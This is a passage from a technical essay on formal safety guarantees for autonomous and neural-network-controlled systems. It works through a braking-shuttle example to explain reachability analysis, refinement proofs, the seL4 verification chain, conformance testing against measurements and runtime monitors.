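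| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

These systems are small. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas the language models behind current AI agents have billions of parameters. The set of instances the tools could settle has hardly changed since 2025. The contrast with the 578-variable linear model shows how much harder nonlinear equations and neural networks make the problem.

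The failures mostly come from loose enclosures. For the spacecraft, CORA's simulations look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues write that its reachable set "explodes". They also blame an awkward specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after its developers shrank the range of each uncertain starting variable to a hundredth of its original width. CROWN-Reach proved the full range by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, which helps to explain why it took almost an hour. In another benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart, acting fifty times a second. CORA found a proof only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40 per cent of its original width, which left under 3 per cent of the original volume.

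The results for the two robots are more encouraging. Their networks have the same size and task, but the developers trained one of them on sets of states instead of single points. This cut CORA's running time from nearly 7 minutes to about 2 s. Engineers can evidently make proofs about a network much easier by training it with the proof in mind.

The tools can also show that a system is unsafe. CORA first simulates a few random runs, and if one breaks the specification, it encloses that run in a reachable set to confirm that the violation is not a numerical error. CORA took about 7 s to show this way that a controller for a 12-variable aeroplane model fails.

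### The disturbance as an opponent

The calculations so far work forwards from a fixed controller to the states it can lead to, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure. It computes what *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls the backward reachable tube: the states from which a worst-case disturbance will make the system fail within a given time, whatever the controller does. The tube covers every moment up to the time limit, as *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains, because safety means never entering the unsafe region. A check of only the final moment would miss a collision if the shuttle had hit a pedestrian and moved clear by then.

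The mathematics treats the problem as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbances. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the failure region, with negative values inside it. The controller tries to maximize the smallest value of l along the path, and the opponent tries to minimize it. V(x) is that smallest value when both play perfectly from x, and the tube is the set of states where V(x) is negative. A program finds V by solving a differential equation backwards in time on a grid of states.

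For the shuttle, let s be the distance to the obstacle and suppose that the brakes can act at once. The opponent may choose any braking rate between 3.34 and 6.66 m/s², and the worst choice is always 3.34. The shuttle is therefore doomed if

s < v²/6.68,

which is about 15 m at a speed of 10 m/s and under 4 m at 5 m/s. Outside this region, some controller can still avoid a collision. An engineer could let the neural network drive as it likes and add a simple device that takes over and brakes before the shuttle enters the region, allowing for the half second before the brakes act. The guarantee would then need no proof about the network, only one about the device.

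According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the disturbance is an opponent that may react to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control. This advantage makes the result conservative. Real disturbances need not be adversarial for the guarantee to hold. A shuttle that is safe against the opponent is also safe against the weather, provided that the weather stays within the opponent's permitted choices. This condition restates the premise about W.

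The grid limits the method to systems with few variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid needs 10,000 points to cover the shuttle's position and speed, and would need 10²⁴ to cover the quadrotor's 12 variables.

### People who might do anything

The same approach can cover people, whom nobody can predict accurately. To keep a model of them readable, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, which means listing several possible next steps without probabilities. The verifier must then prove the specification for every behaviour on the list. Althoff and colleagues describe how autonomous vehicles can apply this idea by computing everywhere surrounding road users could go and treating those places as unsafe.

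Suppose the model's only assumption is that a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. This assumption is modest and easy to understand. From its full speed of 10 m/s, the shuttle needs 0.5 + 10/3.34 = 3.5 s to stop in the worst case, during which the pedestrian can walk 7 m. The shuttle may therefore travel at full speed only if nobody ahead is within 7 m of its path. If somebody is 3 m from the path, the limit is 3.34 m/s, and at 2 m it is 1.67 m/s, little more than walking pace. If a pedestrian is 1 m away, no speed is low enough, because they could step in front of the shuttle in the half second before the brakes act. This shuttle would hardly move on an ordinary street with people on the pavement.

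The engineers can get the shuttle moving by removing behaviours from the list, for instance by assuming that people on the pavement do not step out in front of a vehicle. Most people don't, but the proof then relies on an expectation that the list was meant to remove from the trusted base. The list also cannot show that some behaviours are rare, so a pedestrian who steps out once in a million journeys blocks the proof just as much as one who does so every day.

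In one of the competition's benchmarks, such a choice can change the result. A collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and in most situations the pilot may respond with any of three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to stay clear of another one whatever the pilot chooses. Ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices, so the organisers let tools assume instead that the pilot always chooses by the same rule. With the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and both found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that leads towards the other aircraft. JuliaReach ran only the middle case.

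Even a proof for the unhelpful pilot would not quite cover every pilot. The system's advice depends on where the aircraft is, so a pilot who responds well at one step and badly at the next may receive different advice and end up somewhere that always responding well or always responding badly would not lead to.

In the two-car benchmark, the front car slows down in response to a fixed command of −2 m/s². The tools prove within seconds that the rear car keeps a safe distance, but the proofs do not apply if the front driver makes an emergency stop.

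### Effects that the disturbance set leaves out

Widening W helps only with errors in quantities that the model already contains. If fog cuts the range of the shuttle's sensor from 20 m to 18 m, a shuttle that needs 19.97 m to stop hits the obstacle, even though the brakes work normally and every disturbance stays in W. The model treats the detection distance as a fixed number, so no allowance for the brakes covers an error in it. Engineers could also give the distance a range of values, but someone would first have to think of fog. Similarly, the designers at Thule could have widened the error bounds on every missile track, and their model would still have left out the moon.

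Some omissions concern the machine itself. A digital controller reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. The fourth tool in the competition, immrax, cannot represent this sampling, so it treats the network as responding continuously. On a benchmark with a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax found that it fails. Each answer may well be correct for the model that tool used. The sampling interval is only a twentieth of a second, so a modeller might easily have left it out as a detail.

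The tools are large programs, unlike a proof checker of a few hundred lines, so they remain in the trusted base too. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic, which rounds results outwards so that rounding errors can't make a set too small, but this does not protect against mistakes in the code or in reporting. For a benchmark about controlling the orientation of a rigid body, a table by Sasaki and colleagues lists immrax's result as a violation, while their text describes the benchmark as verified, so a reader cannot tell which result immrax produced.

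## Proving that a simple model covers a more detailed one

An engineer could use a model of how tyres grip a road to derive the claim that full braking slows the shuttle at 3.34 m/s² or more, instead of just asserting it. The derivation has to show that the simple model allows everything the tyre model allows. Any safety proof about the simple model then holds for the tyre model too, so nobody has to run a reachability calculation on the tyre model.

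The standard tool for this is a simulation relation. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, define it for systems that consist of states, possible steps between them, and an observation attached to each state, such as "collided". A relation between detailed and simple states is a simulation relation if every related pair meets two conditions:

- both states show the same observation;
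- for every step the detailed system can take, the simple one can take a step that leaves the two in related states again.

The simple model simulates the detailed one if, in addition, every starting state of the detailed model is related to a starting state of the simple one. Comparing single steps this way takes much less computation than comparing complete runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a closely related definition for the sound abstractions in their level 4 world models. Let f be the rule that gives the detailed model's next states and g the rule for the simple model. Let a be the relation that gives, for each detailed state, the simple states that describe it. Then g is a sound abstraction of f if

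f∘a ⪯ a∘g.

Each side reads from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step, and then the map a translates the result. On the right, a translates first, and then the simple model takes the step. If the models list possible steps without probabilities, ⪯ means that every result possible on the left is also possible on the right.

### A shuttle with five states

Suppose a detailed model of the shuttle has five states: cruising, braking with sliding tyres, braking with gripping tyres, stopped and collided. A cruising shuttle starts to brake, and its tyres either slide or grip. If they slide, they grip at the next step. Once they grip, the shuttle stops at the next step. A stopped or collided shuttle stays in that state.

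The simple model has one braking state, from which the shuttle may keep braking or stop. The table shows the inequality check for each detailed state.

| Detailed state | Detailed step, then translation | Translation, then simple step |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Braking | Braking |
| Braking, tyres sliding | Braking | Braking or stopped |
| Braking, tyres gripping | Stopped | Braking or stopped |
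| Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Collided | Collided | Collided |

Everything in the middle column also appears in the right-hand one, so the abstraction is sound.

In the simple model, a shuttle that starts out cruising can only be cruising, braking or stopped, so it never collides. Suppose the detailed shuttle could collide after n steps. The simple model starts in the translation of the detailed starting state, and each time the detailed shuttle takes a step, the table guarantees that the simple model can move to the translation of the new state. The simple shuttle could therefore also collide after n steps, which is impossible. So the detailed shuttle never collides either.

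The argument requires the translation a to map "collided" in the detailed model to "collided" in the simple one. If a mapped it to "stopped" instead, the inequality would still hold, since a shuttle that has hit a wall has also stopped, but the safety proof would be worthless. Girard and Pappas rule this out by requiring related states to have the same observation. Every detailed state also needs at least one translation, because the inequality doesn't cover states without one.

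### Properties that do not carry over

Claims about what the system *can* do may hold in the simple model but fail in the detailed one. For example, the shuttle can stop in two steps in the simple model. If the tyres always slid first in the detailed model, the shuttle would need three steps there, yet the simple model would still cover the detailed one.

Claims that something good eventually happens are harder to transfer. The detailed shuttle always stops within three steps, but the simple one may brake forever, so nobody can use it to prove that the shuttle stops. An engineer could fix that by adding a step counter to the simple model. Another problem arises if the detailed model includes a software fault that freezes everything once the tyres grip, so that no step leads out of that state. The set of next states is then empty, and the empty set is contained in every set, so the check still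 passes. The detailed shuttle still never collides, but it never stops either. Girard and Pappas avoid this problem by assuming that every state has at least one next step. A proof that every run of the simple model eventually stops then carries over.

A specification can also cover a program that leaks secrets. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives the example of a specification that lets a program return any integer. A program that returns the value of a secret variable satisfies this specification but reveals the secret. One remedy is to leave no choice in the specification about anything an outsider can observe, though this isn't always feasible.

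### Deriving the braking rate from the tyres

In the tyre model, the shuttle's state is its position, its speed and the friction coefficient μ of the road beneath it. On a level road, brakes that use all the available grip decelerate the shuttle at μg. If μ is at least 0.4 everywhere on the route, the deceleration is at least 0.4 × 9.81, or 3.92 m/s². The relation a keeps the position and speed and drops μ. Both models have the same half-second delay before the brakes act. After the delay, the simple model allows any deceleration of at least 3.34 m/s², so it allows every step of the tyre model. The proof that the shuttle stops within 19.97 m in the simple model therefore also applies to the tyre model.

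The tyre model on its own gives a stopping distance of 17.74 m, more than 2 m shorter than the simple model's. This margin lets the simple model also cover details that the engineer adds later, such as a downhill gradient. With a gradient of 5 per cent, the tyre model's lowest braking rate is 3.43 m/s², which the simple model still covers. At 6 per cent, the rate drops to 3.33 m/s² and the proof fails.

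A model with an upper limit on braking can fail to cover a vehicle that brakes harder than the limit. The reachability calculation for the shuttle assumed a braking rate of at most 6.66 m/s², which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.68. Good tyres on dry asphalt often grip better than that, so a tyre model that includes them allows steps that the calculation left out. Trying to prove that the simple model covers the tyre model would expose the mismatch. The engineer could then widen the range of braking rates in the simple model or limit the braking force.

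The trusted base now contains three sentences in place of "full braking slows the shuttle at 3.34 m/s² or more after 0.5 s":

- braking on the route slows the shuttle at μg;
- μ is at least 0.4 wherever and whenever the shuttle runs;
- the brakes act within 0.5 s.

Together, the new assumptions imply the old one, so they cannot be more likely to be true than it is. Strictly speaking, the guarantee now assumes more about the world than before.

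The derivation gives the engineer better access to evidence. A survey crew can measure friction along the whole route on a wet morning without the shuttle. The shuttle's mass cancels out of the formula, so braking tests with an empty shuttle are also evidence about a full one, provided that the brakes are strong enough for the extra load. But the engineer could also measure the braking rate directly by timing a hard stop, which tests brakes, tyres and road together and needs no tyre model. For an ordinary shuttle, the direct test is probably better evidence, and the derivation is mainly useful for conditions that are dangerous or expensive to test. The derivation doesn't help with the brake delay, which someone still has to measure.

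### Models that agree only approximately

Sometimes a simple model nearly covers a detailed one. Suppose the simple shuttle brakes at exactly 5 m/s² as soon as its brakes act, while in the detailed model the braking rate builds up evenly over 0.2 s. The simple model doesn't allow this, so no simulation relation exists. But the detailed shuttle stops in 15.99 m instead of 15 m, and the two positions never differ by more than that 0.99 m. The engineer can therefore treat the last metre before the obstacle as unsafe too. The simple shuttle stops well short of that metre, so the detailed shuttle stops short of the obstacle.

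Girard and Pappas turn this into a general method. They require observations to be within some distance δ of each other, rather than identical. If each system can match the other's steps within that distance, the relation is an approximate bisimulation. For safety, it is enough that the simple model can match the detailed one. To find δ, they look for a function of the two states that is never smaller than the distance between the observations and never grows while the systems take matching steps. If its value starts at δ or less, the observations remain within δ of each other.

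The bound is derived from the equations of the two models it compares, so it doesn't measure how far either model is from a real shuttle. It also has to hold for every starting state and input. Control engineers' usual ways of simplifying a model don't provide such a bound, according to *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2016), because they typically assume that the system starts at zero and may not guarantee a limit on the error.

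A simple model can also cover a probabilistic system. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), the simple model has a set of possible probabilities for each step. If the model covers the detailed system, its probability of meeting the specification is a lower bound on the detailed system's probability under the corresponding controller. The difficulty is constructing sets wide enough to ensure that coverage.

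### Refinement as a statement in a logic

*Differential Refinement Logic*, by Loos and Platzer, provides a way to state and prove coverage in the same language as safety. Its models are programs that mix computer instructions with differential equations. The formula α ≤ β, read "α refines β", means that β can reach every state that α can reach. Under one rule, if α ≤ β and a property holds after every run of β, then it holds after every run of α. Under a second rule, if α ≤ β and α can reach a state with some property, then β can too.

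Their main example compares event-triggered and time-triggered controllers. An event-triggered controller acts at the exact moment an event occurs. Proofs about it are fairly easy, but nobody can build it, because it would have to monitor its sensors continuously. Engineers can build a time-triggered controller, which reads its sensors at intervals, but it is much harder to verify.

Suppose the shuttle's brakes act at once and slow it at 3.34 m/s². From 10 m/s, an event-triggered controller has to brake when the obstacle is 14.97 m away. A controller that checks every tenth of a second might read 15 m, not brake, and read 14 m at the next check, which is too late. If it instead brakes at any reading below 15.97 m, a shuttle that is not yet braking will still be at least 14.97 m away at the next check. The time-triggered controller then refines an event-triggered one that is allowed to brake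 early, and inherits its safety proof. The refinement holds only because of what the controller does just before the shuttle moves, and engineers can use that fact in the logic's proof.

Without such a logic, engineers had to prove every property again after this kind of change, as *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning* describes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) shows how to prove common changes to a model once and reuse the result, with the small trusted core of the theorem prover KeYmaera X checking each use. The paper also shows how a change that seems harmless can go wrong. Suppose someone adds a variable to a loop, and each pass first tests whether it is 0 and then sets it to 1. The second pass fails the test, which ends the model's run. A safety proof about the altered model would therefore cover only the first pass, even though nothing else in the program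 uses the variable.

### Letting failed proofs choose the detail

An engineer still has to decide what a simple model should leave out. Counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, lets a program find this out by trial and error:

1. Build a very coarse model that covers the detailed one.
2. Try to prove it safe. If that works, the detailed model is safe too.
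3. Otherwise, take a run that leads to a failure and replay it in the detailed model.
4. If the detailed model fails as well, report the fault.
5. If it doesn't, split the coarse state where the two runs parted, and try again.

Suppose the coarse model of the shuttle records only whether the obstacle is far away, near or hit. It allows a run from far to near to hit, because "near" includes states where the shuttle is travelling at full speed. In the detailed model, the shuttle has slowed down by the time it is near the obstacle, so the failure isn't real. The program splits "near" into "slow enough to stop" and "too fast to stop". No run of the new model leads from far to "too fast to stop", and the proof succeeds.

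If the detailed model has infinitely many states, the splitting may never end. The method also leaves the detailed model in the trusted base, because the replay in step 3 runs in that model rather than on a real road. If the detailed model doesn't include fog, the program will classify a collision in fog as impossible.

### Six levels of an operating system kernel

The best-known chain of such proofs is for seL4, the kernel that isolated programs from one another on the HACMS drones. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* lists the chain's levels. The last column of the table shows what people would have to trust if the chain ended at a given level.

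| Level | What it describes | What people would still have to trust below it |
|---|---|---|
| Security statements | Which programs may affect or learn about which others | The whole kernel |
| Access-control model | Broad classes of access | The kernel's design and code |
| Abstract specification | The effect of each system call | The kernel's data structures and code |
| Executable specification | The same calls as a program that can run | The C code |
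| C code | What programmers wrote | The compiler, the formal meaning of C, and the hardware |
| Binary code | The instructions that the processor runs | The instruction-set model and the hardware |

Each proof shows that one level does only what the level above it allows. The levels run from the abstract specification down to the binary, so proofs about the specification also hold for the binary. People proved most of the links between levels with a proof assistant, and an automatic tool chain handles the last link, down to the binary. That link is valuable because compilers are large and have bugs. According to *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023), it also means that the proof no longer depends critically on a correct description of the C language.

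The instruction-set model is at the bottom, with no more detailed model beneath it. *HYDRA* (2017), which builds a security system on the seL4 kernel, lists the assumptions of the kernel's correctness proof. The proof assumes that the hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it, and that the hand-written assembly code, boot code and cache handling are correct. It also assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are switched off or trusted, and that nobody can learn secrets by measuring how long operations take.

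The Rowhammer attack on memory chips violates the assumption about hardware. The assumption about timing is needed because an instruction-set model normally describes what an instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes. An attacker who measures execution time can therefore observe something that the higher-level models omit, and further proofs between those levels would not help.

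Other chains have links in the middle that lack a complete proof, and the trusted base has to include every such link. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, using three models, the last of which describes an ARM processor. The upper link is fully proved, but the lower one is proved for only part of the binary code, and that proof relies on assumptions about how the verification tools fit together. In *Secure Memory Management on Modern Hardware* (2020), the link between the abstract and the executable model rests on inspection and careful construction.

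### What a level costs, and how far down the levels go

*Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) reports that the seL4 proof took about 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof script for about 10,000 lines of C. That is about 20 lines of proof per line of code. For a smaller project with two levels of specification and no code, *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) reports about 1,240 lines of specification, 7,800 lines of proof and 12 person-months. The second level took less work than the first because it could reuse about 5,000 lines of the first level's proof.

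None of these chains goes below the instruction set to the processor's circuits, transistors and silicon. Chip designers prove some properties of circuits, but a chain down to physics, which level 4 requires, would need a proved link at every step. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the computational complexity as "immense", and Tegmark and Omohundro list the approximations that would link the steps among the problems still open. The shuttle's tyres also lack a proved link to physics, because engineers measure friction coefficients on roads rather than derive them from molecules.

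AI may make the proofs much easier to produce, which would make longer chains practical. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports moving £18 million meant for training AI models into tools that help AI agents produce proofs.

### Combining proofs about components

Engineers don't build a shuttle as one piece, and they would like to verify its sensor, network and brakes separately. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof about each component states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, express this with two conditions:

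φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)) and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

Here s is the component's state, i its input, u(s, i) its next state and v(s) its output. The first condition is that a component in a safe state φ stays safe if its input meets the assumption α. The second is that a component in a safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee γ.

Combining components requires a proof that their guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumptions. If the brake proof assumes that the sensor detects obstacles 20 m ahead but the sensor guarantees only 18 m, this step fails, and the engineers learn of the mismatch before anyone drives. Two components can rely on each other without circular reasoning because each output depends only on the current state. Safe current states guarantee good current outputs, which guarantee safe states at the next step.

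Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for carrying a guarantee from a coarse model to a detailed one, so engineers could verify simple models of the components, combine them, and transfer the result to the detailed model. The work, funded by ARIA, is so far purely mathematical, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for later.

Neural networks need a further step, because the programs that verify them differ from the proof assistants that handle physics. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that the network satisfies a condition ψ, and the second shows that the whole system is safe when the network is replaced by *any* function that satisfies ψ. For the shuttle, ψ might be "command full braking whenever the obstacle signal is on". Engineers could then retrain the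 network and repeat only the first part. The paper reports only one known earlier attempt to verify such systems this way.

Perception is the hardest component to fit into this scheme. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats combining different kinds of evidence as an open problem and calls for stronger theories of assume-guarantee reasoning when perception is probabilistic. Suppose tests show that the shuttle's camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The brake proof assumes the signal comes on for every obstacle within 20 m. That assumption is false, so the rules above give no guarantee for the combined system, however good the brakes are.

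## Checking the world model against measurements, before and during operation

The proofs about the shuttle's brakes all depend on premises that only measurement can support, such as "the brakes act within 0.5 s" or "full braking slows the shuttle at 3.34 m/s² or more". Engineers can gather evidence for these premises by recording test runs before the shuttle carries anyone, and they can keep gathering it during every journey.

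### Fitting the model to recorded runs

Before operation, control engineers can test a model against a standard called reachset conformance, which Roehm, Althoff and colleagues developed. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) defines it using test cases, each consisting of a planned starting state and series of commands. A model conforms to a real system if, in every test case and at every time step, the model's reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. If the model's reachable sets then avoid the unsafe region, the real system does too.

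Conformance is easier to check than a simulation relation because engineers need only the system's measured outputs, not its full state. Conformance also doesn't require a single run of the model to match a whole recording. One run may account for the shuttle's position after one second and a different run for its position after two. This is enough for safety claims, but not for every claim about the order of events.

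Suppose the engineers start with a model in which full braking slows the shuttle at exactly 5 m/s². They record three hard stops, at 4.6, 5.3 and 4.1 m/s², and none fits the model. They could enlarge the disturbance set W until the model allows 5 ± 0.9 m/s², which covers all three. Centring the range on 4.7 m/s² would require only ± 0.6. A fourth stop at 3.8 m/s² on a damp morning would force them to widen the range again. The shuttle can keep its speed of 10 m/s as long as the range's lower limit is at least 3.34 m/s².

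Lützow and Althoff automate these adjustments with a program that looks for the smallest reachable sets containing every measurement. If engineers already know the equations, the program solves a linear optimisation problem to calculate how far to shift and stretch each disturbance set. If it also has to find unknown parameters, or the equations themselves, no method is guaranteed to find the best answer in finite time. A poor answer makes the sets larger than necessary, but they still contain all the measurements. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) applies the same approach to robots that touch objects, with separate disturbance sets for each phase of contact. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents conformant models as a systematic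 way to build the over-approximations that safety proofs use.

Two easy mistakes can undermine a check of the world model against measurements. The first is to check the measurements with a program that computes loose reachable sets and then prove safety with one that computes tighter sets. A measurement may lie inside the loose set but outside the tight one, so Lützow and Althoff require the sets used in the safety proof to be at least as loose as those used in the check. The second mistake is to discard an awkward recording. If an engineer deletes a stop at 3.1 m/s² because the speed sensor "must have slipped", the guarantee depends on that judgement.

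After the tests, people no longer have to trust an engineer's estimate of W, but they do have to trust that future disturbances will resemble the recorded ones. Lützow and Althoff state that with a finite number of samples, engineers can check conformance for those samples but cannot prove it in general.

### What 3,000 braking tests show

Suppose the engineers fix the limit of 3.34 m/s² in advance, make 3,000 hard stops, and find that every one meets it. By the 3/N rule for trials without an error, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 stop in 1,000 violates the assumption. The rule follows from a short calculation. If a fraction p of all stops fell short, the chance of seeing none of them in 3,000 independent tests would be

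(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The probability of seeing no violations in 3,000 independent tests equals 5 per cent when the chance of a violation per stop is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. A fleet that makes ten hard stops a day could therefore violate the world model's assumption about once every hundred days without contradicting the tests.

The same bound holds if the engineers use the lowest recorded rate as their limit instead of choosing one beforehand. Fitting more limits to the same data weakens the bound. If they also use the highest recorded rate as an upper limit, 3,000 tests show only that no more than about 1 stop in 630 falls outside the range. A model with hundreds of fitted parameters may be consistent with every measurement it was fitted to and still be wrong about the next stop, so engineers need to test it on new runs.

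Independence is a strong assumption here. Suppose the engineers made 30 stops on each of 100 days, and the day's weather largely determined the grip. They then have closer to 100 independent tests than 3,000, and can conclude only that the assumption about grip fails on no more than about 3 per cent of days. If all 100 days were in summer, the tests provide no evidence about ice.

*Staying on Spec* (2026) reports a field check of this kind for a maritime system. Its engineers had estimated a range of disturbances from experiments and computed reachable sets from it. In two of 60 trials in waves, the disturbances fell outside that range. By the same kind of calculation, the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. As the paper points out, a disturbance outside the range does not necessarily push the vessel outside its reachable set, but the soundness theorem does not cover those two trials.

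### Turning a proof into a check on the running system

Test runs cannot show whether the model fits today's journey. A runtime monitor checks this during operation. The obvious thing for it to watch is the specification itself, but an alarm that goes off when the shuttle touches the obstacle is useless. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, instead derive a condition on successive sensor readings from the model that the engineers have proved safe:

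1. Prove φ → [α\*]ψ. Here α is one cycle of the controller and the physics, and α\* is any number of cycles. The formula means that every run starting in a state that satisfies φ ends in one that satisfies the specification ψ.
2. Write x for the values at one reading and x⁺ for those at the next. The formula ⟨α\*⟩(x = x⁺) means that at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second.
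3. Before the system operates, use a theorem prover to find a formula in ordinary arithmetic that implies the one in step 2.
4. During operation, put each new pair of readings into the arithmetic formula. If it holds, carry on. If it fails, hand control to a fallback, such as an emergency stop.

For the braking shuttle, the model allows any rate a of at least 3.34 m/s², and at most 0.1 s between readings. It could have produced the second speed v⁺ after t seconds if some permitted a satisfies v⁺ = v − at. Solving for a removes it from the condition, which leaves

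v − v⁺ ≥ 3.34t and 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1,

while the shuttle is still moving. (The full monitor also checks the position.) If the speed was 10 m/s a tenth of a second ago, it may now be at most 9.67 m/s.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the first state satisfies φ and every successive pair of states passes the monitor, the latest state satisfies ψ. This holds because each passing pair is a transition the model allows, so the whole sequence is a run of the model, and step 1 covers every run of the model.

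Like the disturbance set W, the monitor doesn't need a list of possible causes, and it can also show when a disturbance falls outside W. But it checks only quantities in the model, so it cannot detect a child the sensors missed.

Mitsch and Platzer also derive a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the brakes or valves. In a simulated water tank, this monitor rejected a command for too much inflow, and the fallback drained the tank. Later the simulation added an unmodelled inflow for two seconds. The controller monitor could not have detected this inflow because the commands were fine, but the monitor on the tank's behaviour detected it at the end of the two seconds. The tank stayed within its limits because the disturbance was small.

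### What the monitor still takes on trust

The theorem is about the system's true states, but a monitor receives only sensor readings. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) allows each reading to be wrong by up to a known amount Δ. The monitor checks whether *some* true values within Δ of the readings fit the model, and the engineers must prove that the controller is safe for *all* true values within Δ of them. People still have to trust that the sensors work and that Δ is right.

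Sensor errors can also hide a real deviation. Suppose the shuttle's speed sensor has a Δ of 0.1 m/s and the road is icy, so full braking achieves only 2 m/s². In 0.1 s the shuttle loses 0.2 m/s instead of at least 0.334 m/s, a shortfall of 0.134 m/s. Sensor error alone can make two readings disagree by 0.2 m/s, so a monitor that compares only consecutive readings might never raise an alarm. A monitor that compares each reading with the first will raise one within 0.3 s, because the shortfall keeps growing. Mitsch and Platzer solve the general problem with an estimator that keeps track of what earlier readings have ruled out.

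The system's behavior between readings also has to be assumed, because nobody observes it. In their 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer say that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system can depart from the model by any amount between readings. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the current command would remain safe until the next reading under every deviation up to a limit that someone has to supply.

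The fallback may be the hardest part to justify, because engineers use a model to prove it safe, but it takes over just when readings have shown that a model is wrong. If weak brakes trip a monitor, for example, an emergency stop still has to use those brakes. The proof therefore has to assume that the world differs from the model by only a limited amount, and that the fallback can cope with that difference.

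Engineers can remove much of the software from this list. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to extend the proofs to the controller and monitors that actually run, and tried them on ordinary robot hardware. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the approach in a case study of a published set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

### An alarm that comes too late

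Suppose the shuttle has perfect sensors and meets an obstacle on the icy road at its usual 10 m/s. A tenth of a second after the brakes act, the monitor measures 9.8 m/s, above the model's maximum of 9.67 m/s, and raises the alarm. By then the obstacle is 14 m away, and the shuttle needs 24 m to stop. The fallback is full braking, which the shuttle is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

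The monitor worked as designed, but its readings did not depend on the road's grip until the braking began, so it could not detect earlier that the assumption was false. Mitsch and Platzer note that the system may already be unsafe by the time a monitor detects a deviation from the model, and that a car's controller can estimate only afterwards how far the car's acceleration departed from the command. A prediction monitor could avoid the collision if its limit on deviations allowed for ice, but it would then hold the shuttle to 8 m/s all year.

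So a monitor can protect against a false assumption only if the readings reveal it while there is still time to act. The shuttle's assumptions differ greatly in this respect:

| What goes wrong | What the readings show | When they show it |
|---|---|---|
| The brake pads wear down | Each week's stops are slightly weaker | Weeks before the rate reaches 3.34 m/s² |
| Fog shortens the sensor's range | A signpost 20 m away is not detected | Before an obstacle appears, if there is a signpost |
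| The road is icy | The speed falls too slowly | After braking has started |
| A pedestrian steps out just ahead | The pedestrian's new position | As it happens |

Engineers can sometimes move an assumption up this table. For example, the shuttle could brake briefly every hundred metres to test the road. The test would have to demand the full 3.34 m/s², because a gentle test at 1 m/s² would succeed on ice that can support only 2 m/s². Braking that hard so often would be uncomfortable for passengers. The test would also measure only the road under the wheels, while the guarantee depends on the next 20 m, so people would still have to trust that the grip doesn't change much over that distance. That is a much smaller assumption than good grip everywhere on the route all year, although a frozen puddle would make it false.

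### Measuring the errors of a learned world model

The shuttle's model is a few equations that people can read. Many AI systems instead use a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what will happen after each action. Engineers measure its errors by comparing its predictions with recordings that were not used in training. They can test a single step, or feed the network's predictions back in as inputs for many steps.

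A small error in one step can become a large one later. Suppose a network overestimates the shuttle's braking by 0.1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, its speed is wrong by 0.01 m/s, which is too small for any sensor to detect. After three seconds, its position is wrong by 0.45 m, far more than the 3 cm margin in the proof for the weakest permitted brakes.

A low average error can also hide large errors in rare conditions. If 10 of 10,000 recorded stops were on ice, a network could overestimate the deceleration by 3 m/s² in those ten, predict the rest perfectly, and have an average error of 0.003 m/s². A planning program makes this problem worse because it searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and so tends to pick actions whose outcomes the network overestimates.

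### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses measured errors to set a limit on the next one. It works with any model, however poor. Suppose engineers set aside 999 recorded stops that the network was not trained on and compute its prediction error for each. They take the 990th smallest error as the limit. The error for the next stop then has at least a 99 per cent chance of being within that limit.

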